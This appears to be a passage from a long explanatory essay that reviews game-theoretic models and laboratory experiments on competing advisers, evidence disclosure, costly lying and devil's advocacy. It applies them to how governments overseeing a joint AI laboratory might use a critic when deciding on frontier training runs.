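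Not every decision-maker reasons like this. Members who take silence at face value will keep their estimate at 25 percent when the true figure is 45. A critic who has the same result and wants the estimate to be high solves this problem. The staff disclose every result below 25 and the critic discloses every result above it, so the members learn the truth without thinking about anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can bring out the truth in this way when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. It generally fails otherwise, since two advisers who both want the run to go ahead would withhold the same bad result. This is probably the best theoretical argument for an opposing brief, because the brief works even if ministers infer nothing from an adviser's silence.

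### Why the critic needs the same evidence

The critic can reveal only the evidence it has. If it sees half of the staff's results, members who take its silence to mean that a result is not bad will miss half of the bad ones. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) points out that many discussions of competition implicitly assume that both sides have the same information.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) model an adviser who may have no evidence and cannot prove it, so members can't tell whether a silent adviser has nothing to show or is hiding something. If there is a 50 percent chance that the staff in the example have no result, they will show a result of 5, 15 or 25 percent and hide one of 35 or 45 percent. Members who hear nothing will put the danger at about 29 percent, which is lower than either hidden result and so better for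 the staff.

Suppose the critic runs a separate test instead of seeing the staff's result. Kartik and colleagues proved that if showing or hiding evidence involves no expense or penalty, and advisers' payoffs are proportional to the decision-maker's belief, the staff will hide exactly the same results as before. This is because the staff want their own evidence to look as good as possible whatever the critic finds. The separate test still gives the members information, but the critic needs the staff's own data to make the staff disclose more.

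### Paying people to look

In the models discussed so far, the evidence already exists. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how a decision-maker can get people to search for it. Effort is hard to observe, and a contract that depends on the quality of evidence is hard to enforce. The decision is much easier to verify, so in this model pay depends on it.

Suppose the members can enlarge the laboratory's computing budget, cut it or leave it alone. Searching for reasons to enlarge it and searching for reasons to cut it each cost *K* and succeed with probability 0.5. If only one search succeeds, the members make the change it supports. If both succeed or both fail, they leave the budget alone.

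The members hire one neutral investigator, who earns a fee only if the budget changes. An investigator who makes one search has a 50 percent chance of earning the fee. An investigator who commits to both searches has the same chance, 25 percent from an increase and 25 percent from a cut. The second search costs *K* but doesn't raise the chance of earning the fee, because the budget stays the same if the investigator finds evidence on both sides, just as it does if the investigator finds none.

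An investigator who can see the result of one search before starting the other will stop if the first finds evidence, because a second search could only cancel it out. An investigator who has evidence for both sides will hide the evidence for one. Either way, the budget changes in 75 of 100 cases, whereas two full searches, honestly reported, would justify a change in only 50. In a third of those 75 cases, the members see evidence for only one side when full searches would have found evidence for both.

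Changing the fee doesn't fix this. An investigator who earns more for a change has a reason to stop after a success. One who earns more for no change has a reason to stop after a failure, because finding evidence for the other side would change the budget. Paying more for a change in one direction turns the investigator into an advocate for that direction.

Dewatripont and Tirole propose doing that deliberately, with two people. One earns a fee only if the budget rises, and the other only if it falls. An advocate wins only if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.25 when both search. A fee of 4*K* therefore just covers the cost of searching. (If each search succeeds with probability *x*, the fee is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)].) The members pay 2*K* on average, exactly the cost of the two searches, and they see all the evidence that either search finds.

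Unlike George's advocates, who already had their departments' interests to defend, advisers in this model don't need to be biased beforehand, because the fee creates the bias. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues one side. For example, someone who already thinks the budget is too large needs less incentive to look for reasons to cut it.

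### Searching in turn

These fees stop working when evidence arrives gradually. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) divided the search into two rounds. Suppose each round costs *K*, there is a 75 percent chance that evidence for a given side exists, and a round finds existing evidence two-thirds of the time. The first round then succeeds half the time, as before. If it fails, the chance that the evidence exists falls to 50 percent, so the second round succeeds only a third of the time.

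If the advocate for a larger budget finds something in the opening round, the critic can at best keep the budget unchanged, and will stop working if paid only for cuts. To keep both advocates searching, the members must pay each of them 3*K* when the budget stays the same and 6*K* when it moves that advocate's way. On average each advocate then does work costing 1.5*K* and earns 3*K*.

The members can save money by having one side finish before the other starts. If the advocate for a larger budget has found evidence, the critic earns a fee for keeping the budget unchanged. If not, the critic earns a fee for a cut. Each advocate now earns 2*K* for the same 1.5*K* of work, but the process takes four rounds instead of two. If there is time for only two rounds, one for each side, the members pay no more than the cost of the work but get a less thorough search.

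Beniers and colleagues compare this to European budgets, where spending ministries make their case and the finance ministry then looks for arguments against it. A laboratory could likewise have its critic start from the staff's finished proposal. In the cheap-talk models, the decision-maker could learn less when one adviser spoke after hearing the other, but when the evidence is verifiable, this order makes the critic cheaper. It can also make some searches unnecessary. Members who lean towards refusing a run can ask for the case in favour first, and commission the case against only if the first case contains something that needs answering.

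### How a critic can weaken the staff's effort

Governments may not be able to offer fees of this kind. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies advisers who care only about what the decision-maker believes, and who choose how much effort to put into finding evidence they can later hide. It finds that adding an adviser, even one with the opposite bias, reduces the effort of the existing advisers.

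A numerical example helps explain the reason. Suppose a run is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The staff's investigation has a 50 percent chance of producing a result, and a result is right 80 percent of the time. The staff show reassuring results and hide alarming ones. A reassuring result raises the members' estimate of the chance that the run is safe to 80 percent. Silence lowers it to 40 percent, because the staff might be hiding an alarming result. The staff therefore gain 40 percentage points by having a reassuring result to show.

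Now suppose there is also a critic, who has an equally good but separate test and shows only alarming results. If the staff show their reassuring result, they still expect the members to end up at 80 percent on average. If the staff keep quiet, the members start from 40 percent. But the run is probably safe, so the critic will probably have nothing alarming to show, and the members will take that as a good sign. On average they would end up at 44 percent. Showing the reassuring result now raises the average by only 36 points, so the staff gain about a tenth less from investigating.

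The critic's incentive to find evidence weakens for the same reason. The members have more advisers, but each adviser knows less, and Kartik and colleagues showed that a decision-maker may do better with one biased adviser than with several. Like-minded advisers also weaken each other's incentive to find evidence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an adviser values every one-point shift in the decision-maker's belief equally. In a yes-or-no vote, staff care mainly about whether the estimate crosses the members' threshold, so they gain little from a shift that leaves it on the same side. Dewatripont and Tirole also avoid the problem by letting the decision-maker promise payments that depend on the outcome. The two papers differ more in whether they assume someone will pay for the search than in what they assume about human nature.

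### When showing or hiding is costly

Showing evidence can also be a burden. A laboratory that publishes a safety test may reveal trade secrets, and someone must prepare the material. Suppose that showing a reassuring result is worthwhile for the staff only if it gains them more than 38 points of the members' belief. Without a critic it gains them 40 points, so they benefit from showing it. With the critic present it gains them only 36, so they keep quiet.

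In their 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues proved that, in their model, each additional adviser makes the others disclose less when disclosure is costly. The decision-maker can end up worse off as a result, even if the advisers have opposite biases. With several advisers, the decision-maker can also lose when the cost of disclosure falls or an adviser becomes more likely to have evidence, although either change would help if there were only one adviser.

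The effect reverses when advisers expect a penalty for hiding evidence. In the same example, hiding an alarming result keeps the members at 40 percent instead of letting them fall to 20, so it is worth 20 points to staff on their own. With a critic present, it is worth about 18. If the expected penalty is 19 points, staff alone will hide every alarming result, while staff who face a critic will disclose some of them. Kartik and colleagues found that when concealment is penalized, an additional adviser always helps, by supplying evidence and by leading the others to disclose more.

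They give the example of Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In practice, advisers can lose by disclosing evidence or by hiding it, and the larger loss determines the direction of the effect. In a joint laboratory that guards its secrets closely and rarely punishes omissions, advisers lose more by disclosing, so the effect goes in the wrong direction.

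### When competition cannot reduce information

Gentzkow and Kamenica reached a much more favourable conclusion about competition in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016). In their model, advisers start with no private information and publicly choose which tests to run. The tests cost nothing, and advisers can send verifiable messages about the results.

In the earlier example of a vote on a training run, the members think the run has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and they approve any run whose chance is below 25 percent. If only the staff can run tests, they will run none, because the members already plan to approve. If only the critic can run tests, the critic will design an oversensitive test that sounds an alarm for every dangerous run and for just under a third of the safe ones. An alarm then raises the chance of danger to slightly more than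 25 percent, so the members refuse. They refuse about 40 percent of runs but gain almost nothing from the test, because after an alarm they are nearly indifferent between approving and refusing.

If both the staff and the critic can run tests, neither outcome lasts. The staff can add a follow-up to the critic's test that identifies a few of the dangerous runs among the alarms, which brings the share of dangerous runs among the remaining alarms back below 25 percent. The critic can then test those further. Whenever the members are left uncertain, either the staff or the critic can gain by adding a test, so in the only equilibrium the members learn whether the run is dangerous.

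The argument requires that each adviser can add any information to whatever the others reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such a setting *Blackwell-connected*, after the statistician David Blackwell. In this setting, competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, because no one can take away what another adviser has revealed, and everyone can add to it. An earlier paper, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011), includes the caveat that evidence differs in kind as well as amount, and that competing advisers may settle on revealing something less useful than what the decision-maker would otherwise have learned.

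A critic who can inspect and retest the staff's own system comes fairly close to meeting the condition, unlike one who receives only a written summary. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that strictly opposed advisers usually reveal everything even if their tests are independent of each other. This can fail if each adviser has only a very limited set of tests. A version of the result still holds if each has just one basic test but can repeat it without limit, so a critic with a narrow tool and plenty of time may be more useful than one with a broad remit and little time.

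The assumptions are generous. Real tests cost money, and that cost produces the pessimistic results on effort. No test available before a training run can show for certain what the resulting system will do. At best, competition would reveal everything the feasible tests can show.

### Lies that cost something

Much of what a laboratory tells its owners falls between cheap talk and hard evidence. A claim that a safeguard "reduces the risk substantially" can be exaggerated, but greater exaggeration carries a greater risk of disgrace or a lawsuit. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, modelled a decision-maker with only two options and two perfectly informed advisers with opposed interests, who can misreport but lose more the bigger the lie.

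*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) uses this model to compare one adviser with two. In one numerical case, the value *v* to the members of approving a run instead of refusing it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Approval is worth *v* + 1 to the staff and *v* − 1 to the critic. A lie of size *d* reduces the liar's payoff by *d*².

When staff advise alone, they claim that *v* is 0.39 whenever it is between −0.39 and 0.39, and otherwise tell the truth. At *v* = −0.39, they gain 0.61 from approval and lose the same amount by overstating *v* by 0.78. Below that, they would lose more by lying than they would gain from approval. Members who hear 0.39 know that the true value is as likely to be below zero as above it, and they approve. About 15 percent of the time, therefore, they approve a run they should have refused.

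When a critic with the opposite preferences and the same cost of lying also reports, both tell the truth if *v* is outside that range. Inside it, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. The members follow whichever report is further from zero. They now make mistakes in both directions, sometimes refusing good runs, but their total loss is smaller.

Vaccari found equilibria in which the decision-maker always makes the right choice, but they rely on odd beliefs about unexpected reports and fail standard robustness tests. Full revelation under cheap talk had the same problem. But when lying has a downside for advisers, the decision-maker learns some of the truth even if the two advisers are strictly opposed.

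Competition is not always better in this model. Suppose the members refuse any run for which the staff claim less than 1. If *v* is below zero, the staff would lose more by claiming 1 than they would gain from approval, so they do not make the claim. If *v* is above zero, they gain more than they lose, so they make it. The members then decide correctly every time without a critic. Sanesi and Vaccari proved that a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker does better with one adviser than with two. Their comparison favouring competition uses a rule for choosing among equilibria that excludes such demanding standards, on the grounds that a claim just below 1 should be almost as convincing as a claim of 1. A government might reasonably object that it can write a demanding standard into the laboratory's charter.

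Their main result is that adding the critic improves the members' decisions, compared with the outcome their rule selects for the staff alone, if lying is costly enough for the critic. As that cost rises, the critic's distortions disappear, but the threat of contradiction still restrains the staff. The required cost may be high in general, but in the class of cases that includes this example, if the critic's bias is the mirror image of the staff's, lying need only be at least as costly for the critic as for the staff. Better decisions for the members do not always raise total welfare once the advisers' gains and losses are counted, which could matter to a government whose citizens work at the laboratory.

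The case for advocates over neutral investigators is also weaker when advisers can lie at a cost. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that adversarial trials beat a neutral inquiry when facts are fully verifiable, and suspected that the result depended on verifiability. An earlier version of Vaccari's work, *Competition in Signaling* (2021), applied its model to courts and confirmed Shin's suspicion, showing that a neutral inquiry may be better when the parties can distort the facts.

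### What the models require in practice

To use these results, a joint laboratory would have to give its critic the staff's test data and the ability to run more tests on the same system. The members would also need to know which tests the staff had run, since unravelling depends on knowing that a result exists. They could learn this from a log of every test started, which the staff could not edit.

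Penalties for misstatement should apply to the critic as well as the staff. Devil's advocates often escape them, because everyone knows they are playing a part and forgives some exaggeration. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, such leniency means the critic loses little by lying, which makes the critic's brief less useful. Penalties on one side can also improve the other side's behaviour. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that under some conditions advisers' honesty encourages honesty in one another when they lose something by falsifying or concealing information.

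However, a strict duty to disclose may discourage advisers from looking for evidence, because if they must reveal every result, they cannot expect to move the members' belief in their favour on average. Xu and Suen showed that more freedom to hide evidence can lead to more disclosure for this reason, and they cite work suggesting that compulsory publication would deter drug companies from running some trials. Members who require the staff to disclose every test should therefore also decide which tests the staff must run, and pay for them.

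The critic's pay should depend on the case the critic argues. A critic paid a flat fee for an opposing brief has a reason to write it but little reason to spend three months looking for a flaw. Dewatripont and Tirole's fee would reward the critic when the vote goes against the staff. That is awkward for a public body. It also rewards exaggeration where evidence is hard to verify, so it makes sense only alongside the penalties. Reappointing a critic whose findings have changed a vote, or giving that critic a larger budget, might have much the same effect if the member governments can agree on the reward before they know how the vote will go.

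## Laboratory experiments with competing advisers

Experiments with paid volunteers can show which of the rival equilibria, if any, people's behavior comes close to, and how much a second adviser helps in practice.

### One adviser or two

Battaglini and colleagues tested the model in which the decision is a single number. They recruited 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for their main sessions. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to one or two advisers. Each adviser sent a number to a decision-maker, who then chose a number. Decision-makers earned 100 points minus a fiftieth of the squared distance between their choice and the true number. Advisers earned points in the same way, but one adviser's target was above the true number and the other's was the same distance below it. This distance, called the bias,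 was 10 in some sessions and 20 in others.

Everyone knew the biases and saw the true number at the end of each round. The computer then formed new groups, so nobody could build a reputation.

The table compares the decision-makers' average losses with the predictions for one adviser and for Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium with two advisers. Losses are squared distances on the scale from 0 to 100, so they are 10,000 times those in the earlier table. A decision-maker who always chose 50 would lose 833 on average.

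| Bias | One adviser: predicted | One adviser: observed | Two opposed advisers: predicted | Two opposed advisers: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 308 | 134 | 53 | 94 |
| 20 | 608 | 383 | 427 | 307 |

The second adviser reduced the loss by 40 at low bias and by 76 at high bias, while theory predicted reductions of 255 and 182. The typical error fell from about 11.6 points to 9.7 at low bias, and from 19.6 to 17.5 at high bias.

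Neither reduction was statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting one. People in the same session influence each other, so Battaglini and colleagues treated each group of participants who played among themselves as one observation, which left four for each arrangement. With so few, their test gives a result below the usual 5 percent threshold only if the two-adviser groups do better in at least 15 of the 16 possible pairings with one-adviser groups. At high bias they did better in 13, and three of the four had lower losses than every one-adviser group.

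Rough 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the group averages run from a harm of 44 to a benefit of 124 at low bias, and from a harm of 70 to a benefit of 221 at high bias. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit at either level of bias. They are also compatible with the predicted benefit at high bias, but not with the predicted benefit of 255 at low bias.

Battaglini and colleagues also ran smaller sessions in which the same people stayed together for all 30 rounds. In these sessions, adding a second adviser cut the loss significantly at low bias, from 111 to 46, but the drop from 501 to 285 at high bias was not significant. Three of the six low-bias trios had losses below 17, close to full revelation. These sessions may be the better guide to a joint laboratory, because its staff, a standing critic and the member governments would also deal with each other repeatedly,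 but six trios are a very small sample.

### Why the second adviser added so little

A second adviser helped less than theory predicts, mostly because single advisers were more informative than predicted. At low bias, the benefit of a second adviser was 215 smaller than predicted. Decision-makers with one adviser did 174 better than predicted, which accounts for about four-fifths of the difference, and those with two did 41 worse. At high bias, decision-makers did better than predicted with either number of advisers, but they exceeded the prediction by more with one.

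Economists call this *overcommunication*, and it is common in experiments with one adviser. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two kinds of explanation. People may dislike lying, or they may think only a step or two ahead about how others will interpret their messages. If the students who act as single advisers are informative mainly because they are reluctant to deceive a stranger over small sums, joint laboratory staff with careers at stake may be less forthcoming. A critic would then add more than the Hong Kong results suggest.

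Some evidence suggests that competition itself makes advisers less honest. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) gave some participants instructions in political language and others in abstract terms, to vary how much they minded lying. They concluded that competition crowds out the reluctance to lie. *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication*, a 2021 experiment, found that overcommunication became statistically insignificant with two advisers, whether they reported at the same time or in turn, but that decision-makers still trusted the advice too much.

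A second adviser did not help when advisers spoke in turn either. Minozzi and Woon (2019) tested this arrangement, varying the number of advisers, the size of their biases and whether the biases were opposed. Krishna and Morgan's model predicts that a second opinion will help when the biases are opposed, but decision-makers did no better with one, whether or not the biases were opposed. They learned about the same amount in every condition, and more than theory predicts.

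### Exaggeration and averaging

In the Hong Kong sessions with two advisers, the true number lay between the two reports more than 95 percent of the time. The advisers' targets were 20 points apart at low bias and 40 points apart at high bias, but their reports were 48 and 75 points apart on average.

Decision-makers mostly chose a number near the average of the reports, which works well if both sides exaggerate equally. If the truth is 40 and the advisers report 65 and 15, the average is 40. Averaging works less well near the ends of the scale. If the truth is 20 and each adviser tries to exaggerate by 30, the lower report cannot go below 0, so the reports are 50 and 0 and their average is 25. Averaging also rewards whoever exaggerates more, because every extra 10 points in one report moves the decision by 5.

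That incentive may explain what happened when Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisers report at the same time to a decision-maker who didn't know their biases. The advisers consistently exaggerated, but by less than would have served them best. Their exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, whose later experiment is described below, nevertheless characterise the outcome as close to fully revealing. Both descriptions can be true, since opposite exaggerations can cancel out for many rounds before the reports become too extreme to be useful.

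Competition can also change what a message means. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, reports an experiment on promises and trust in which competitors promised more but did not hand over more. People who understand this inflation can correct for it, but a minister who reads one opposing brief a year may not know how much to discount the advice.

### The confusion effect

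Battaglini and colleagues coined the term "confusion effect" for another possible reason for the small benefit, which is that decision-makers may freeze and ignore all advice. Those who do should choose 50. With two advisers and high bias, 10.7 percent of choices were within half a point of 50, although the true number was in that range only 0.5 percent of the time. At low bias, the figures were 4 percent and 1.2 percent. Decision-makers with only one adviser chose 50 less often, but the difference was statistically significant only at high bias.

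These choices may have been reasonable. Advisers often reported the most extreme numbers available, especially when their bias was high. A decision-maker who hears 0 and 100 can infer only that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle, so 50 is a sensible choice. The experiment does not cleanly separate cases where decision-makers ignored useful information from cases where the advisers gave them little to use.

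The direct loss from freezing also appears to be modest. Suppose every choice near 50 came from a decision-maker who had learned nothing, and the truth in those rounds could have been any number from 0 to 100. Those choices would then account for about 89 of the total loss of 307 at high bias, and 33 of the 94 at low bias. This calculation would miss any decision-makers who discounted the advice without ignoring it completely. Even so, the evidence that the confusion effect shapes people's choices is stronger than the evidence that it is the main reason a second adviser helps so little.

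Another 120 of the Hong Kong students played under the closed rule, in which the decision-maker chose between one adviser's proposal and a status quo of 50. Average losses were 131 at low bias and 368 at high bias, almost the same as with one adviser and a free choice. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium predicts 73 and 187. The closed rule showed no sign of its predicted advantage over the open rule at high bias. Proposers did benefit from drafting, as predicted. At low bias, they moved the average decision about 6.6 points in their favour, compared with a predicted 6. Decision-makers also kept the status quo more often than predicted, perhaps because of the same confusion.

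### Advice on more than one issue

Results are better when each adviser can be trusted about something different. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version of Battaglini's idea with 492 students in Taiwan over 50 rounds. The computer chose one of four cells in a grid (left or right, up or down), and the decision-maker tried to pick the same one. Neither adviser wanted the decision-maker to succeed. But if one adviser told the truth about left or right, the other did best by telling the truth about up or down, and vice versa.

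In the last 30 rounds of the experiment by Lai and colleagues, decision-makers found the right cell 48 percent of the time with two advisers and 39 percent with one. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. In a version where each adviser agreed with the decision-maker on one dimension whatever the other adviser did, the figures were 73 percent and 45 percent. The experiment had only four sessions of each game, but in both comparisons every two-adviser session did better than every one-adviser session.

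The experimenters then changed the rules so that one adviser could speak only about left or right and the other only about up or down. In the first version of the game, this raised the success rate from 48 to 84 percent. The rule removed the irrelevant half of each report, so the advisers could no longer contradict each other. It gave them no new information and did not change what they wanted.

The improvement disappeared when Lai and colleagues removed one of the four cells. Two reports could now together indicate a cell that did not exist, as when two budget requests add up to more than the budget. Success fell from 84 to 50 percent on a measure that also took account of the messages. Full revelation was still an equilibrium in theory, but only if decision-makers responded to an impossible pair of reports in an implausible way, which they did not do.

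Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a harder version with 249 participants in New York. The right decision was a position on each of two circles marked in degrees, with 129,600 possible combinations. They measured performance on a scale where 0 percent meant doing no better than without information and 100 percent meant always finding the exact answer.

When each adviser had a bias on one circle and none on the other, decision-makers scored 77 percent in the final rounds, and 58 of 240 decisions were exactly right. The decision-maker only had to follow each adviser on the circle where that adviser had no bias. When the advisers had opposite biases of 45 degrees on the first circle and the same bias of 45 degrees on the second, decision-makers scored 39 percent. In an intermediate treatment, they scored 56 percent. Only one of the 665 decisions in these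 last two treatments was exactly right.

The reports still contained enough information to work out the true positions. Suppose these are 100 and 200. One adviser exaggerates by 40 degrees on each circle and the other by 60, so they report 60 and 160 on the first circle and 240 and 260 on the second. Because they exaggerate in opposite directions on the first circle, the gap of 100 between their reports is the sum of their exaggerations, which average 50. Subtracting 50 from the average report on the second circle, 250, gives 200. Similarly, subtracting half the gap of 20 on the second circle from the average report on the first, 110, gives 100.

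Participants rarely reasoned this way. They combined the two reports sensibly within each circle, but did not measurably use one circle to interpret the other. On the circle where both advisers exaggerated in the same direction, they subtracted about 29 degrees regardless of how far apart the reports were on the other circle. Vespa and Wilson attribute most of the lost performance to this mistake, and at most half to noise in the advisers' reports.

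A joint laboratory could easily face the same problem. Its staff and its critic might disagree about computing power but both want a larger safety budget, since both would spend some of it. In principle, ministers could use the size of the disagreement about computing power to help estimate how much both had inflated the budget, but they are unlikely to manage this from two briefs. They would probably do better to ask each adviser only about matters in which that adviser has no stake, if they know which those are.

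### Yes-or-no decisions and penalties for lying

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, studied a choice between two options, which leaves advisers less room to be partly right. Advisers were penalised for lying, much as in the model by Vaccari described earlier. The researchers ran the experiment online in 2021 with 192 students from the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always earned 800 points more if the guess was "positive", and the other earned 800 more if it was "negative". An adviser lost about 8 points for each unit of exaggeration.

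Decision-makers were wrong 27.8 percent of the time with one adviser and 26.0 percent with two, and Albertazzi and colleagues concluded that competition had not improved decisions. Adding a second adviser roughly doubled the total amount that advisers spent on lying, because each of the two lied about as much as a single adviser did.

When both reports had the same sign, decision-makers followed them at least 97 percent of the time. When the reports conflicted, decision-makers guessed "negative" 51 percent of the time. Albertazzi and colleagues interpret this to mean that people disregarded conflicting reports, which would be the confusion effect again. But decision-makers who always sided with the more extreme report would also guess "negative" about half the time, because each adviser would be the more extreme one about half the time. The overall percentage therefore can't show whether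 people ignored the conflicting reports or compared them carefully.

In the one-adviser sessions, an adviser who lied by 96 units would have lost the whole 800 points, so a decision-maker could have been right every time by guessing "positive" only after a report of at least 96. Participants did not find this rule, and guessed "positive" after about four in five positive reports. For a demanding standard to work, someone probably has to write it down in advance, for example in a laboratory's charter.

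Penalties looked more effective in earlier experiments on expert testimony. In two studies by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins, published in 2008 and 2009, volunteers answered maths problems after hearing from competing experts who knew the answers. In some sessions, an expert lost a fixed sum for each false statement or faced a chance that someone would check it. Volunteers' decisions improved more with these measures than with competition alone, particularly among those who were weaker at maths. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that the experimenters could not observe what the volunteers already believed about the answer, which makes it hard to compare the results with an exact prediction. The penalty was also the same for small and large lies.

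The effect of competition also seems to depend on what the audience can see. In *Trust me* (2022), sellers who knew the quality of their products competed for buyers. The sellers lied much more under competition, the buyers failed to allow for it, and competition did not make people better off. In *Reducing Misinformation* (2023), senders chose how accurate their messages would be, and receivers could see that accuracy before deciding which message, if any, to affirm. Competition led senders to choose much higher accuracy. The games and payoffs differed, but the results suggest that competition rewards honesty when the audience can recognise it.

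### Advisers who find or disclose evidence

The experiments with verifiable evidence are fewer but more encouraging. The review by Albertazzi and colleagues reports that unravelling is incomplete with only one adviser. It also reports that *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019) found significantly more disclosure, and better results for decision-makers, when advisers competed, although they still withheld some evidence. This fits the argument that competition helps decision-makers who are not sceptical enough on their own.

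*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, tested how adversaries behave when they must pay for evidence. Two participants who wanted different decisions could buy information, which became public immediately, so neither could hide an unwelcome result. In theory, when information becomes more expensive for one side, that side buys less and the other buys more. Participants behaved this way over 40 matches, with little sign of learning. About 15 percent of their choices were mistakes. They bought too much 39 percent of the time and too little 8 percent of the time, though these rates appear to be shares of the occasions when each mistake was possible.

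Adversaries therefore searched at least as much as the theory predicts, which is reassuring given the concern that a critic might reduce the staff's effort. The result does not directly test that concern, which comes from models in which advisers could conceal what they found. The effect of unequal costs is less reassuring. Testing a frontier AI system is far cheaper for the staff who built it than for an outside critic. If the critic cuts back, the staff may run more tests, but they will have most reason to test when the public evidence is going against them and to stop when it favours them. Giving the critic cheap access to the system is one way to meet George's condition that advocates should have roughly equal resources.

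### From students to ministers

Nearly all the advisers in these experiments knew the right answer, unlike the experts who would advise on a training run. Participants in Hong Kong knew that the right answer was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and they knew each adviser's exact bias. No minister knows the equivalent odds for a training run or the exact biases of the experts advising on it.

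The advice in these experiments was also limited to a number, so decision-makers could not ask for reasons, look for a contradiction in an argument or request another test. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, raise the possibility that numerical messages encourage people to exaggerate, in which case the laboratory setup would have produced some of the pattern. Experiments in which AI systems debate before a less informed judge are closer to real advice in this respect.

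Students had a large advantage over ministers because they saw the truth after every round and could learn how much to discount the advice. A government might vote on a major training run only once every year or two, and might never find out whether a run it refused would have been dangerous. On the other hand, a minister has officials who can study the advisers' records and spend weeks on a brief. The students also had little reason to think hard about two conflicting reports. Under the Hong Kong payment formula, the second adviser was worth less than one point in 100 per round to decision-makers at low bias, and about one and a half points at high bias.

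The biggest difference between the Hong Kong experiment and government may be what happens when people ignore the advice. In the experiment, a confused decision-maker chose 50, halfway between the extremes. A government that ignores conflicting advice does what it already planned to do. In the earlier example, the members start with a 10 percent estimate of danger and approve any run below 25 percent, so confused members would approve. The staff could therefore win approval without refuting a critic's evidence, as long as they contradicted it convincingly enough that the members gave up trying to decide who was right. If the laboratory's rules instead required positive evidence of safety before any run, confusion would lead to a refusal, which would benefit the critic.

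## Experiments with appointed critics and opposing expert groups

In the experiments described so far, the advisers disagreed because the experimenters paid them for different outcomes. A group can also create disagreement by assigning someone to object. Management researchers have tested this approach since the 1970s, mostly by asking groups to solve business cases.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

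These studies compare several ways of reaching a decision. In the *expert approach*, decision-makers work from the analyses and proposals of staff experts, as member governments would if they heard only the laboratory's staff. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* treats this approach as the traditional one. *Devil's advocacy* adds a critic who attacks the proposal but need not offer an alternative. *Dialectical inquiry* adds an opponent who starts from contrary assumptions, builds a rival plan on them and debates it. In a *consensus* group, members just discuss the case until they agree.

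Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus using groups of business students. In the first two methods, half of each group wrote down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The other half criticised these (devil's advocacy) or countered them with its own (dialectical inquiry), and the two halves then worked towards a version both could accept. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

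Part of the benefit seems to come from using what individual members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its members. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the experiments on both methods. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear, and researchers still disagree about which method is better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*,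 found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a management game with students and experienced managers. It favoured dialectical inquiry for long-term planning and found that participants liked it best.

The results are too mixed to give a joint laboratory much reason to prefer one of the two methods. The advantage over having no critic is more consistent, but most of these studies measured it by judges' ratings of the plan, because a business case has no right answer to check against. The critics could find flaws in the reasoning but not missing evidence, because they had the same case file as everyone else, whereas an outside critic of a training run would usually know less than the staff.

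Disagreement in working organisations also looks less helpful than it does in these experiments. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that those with more disagreement about their tasks performed somewhat worse, with a correlation of about −0.23. A larger 2012 review by de Wit, Greer and Jehn found an average correlation close to zero, with better results in top management teams and where the disagreement stayed impersonal. These are correlations, and a team may argue because it is already failing. Still, they suggest that a short written brief from someone outside the team is a safer way to organise conflict than a permanent opponent within it.

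### Appointed critics and sincere ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters if a critic is sincere. In one of their experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants learned that two other people agreed with them that the award should be low. A third person either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. In both cases, the dissenter made the same arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance.

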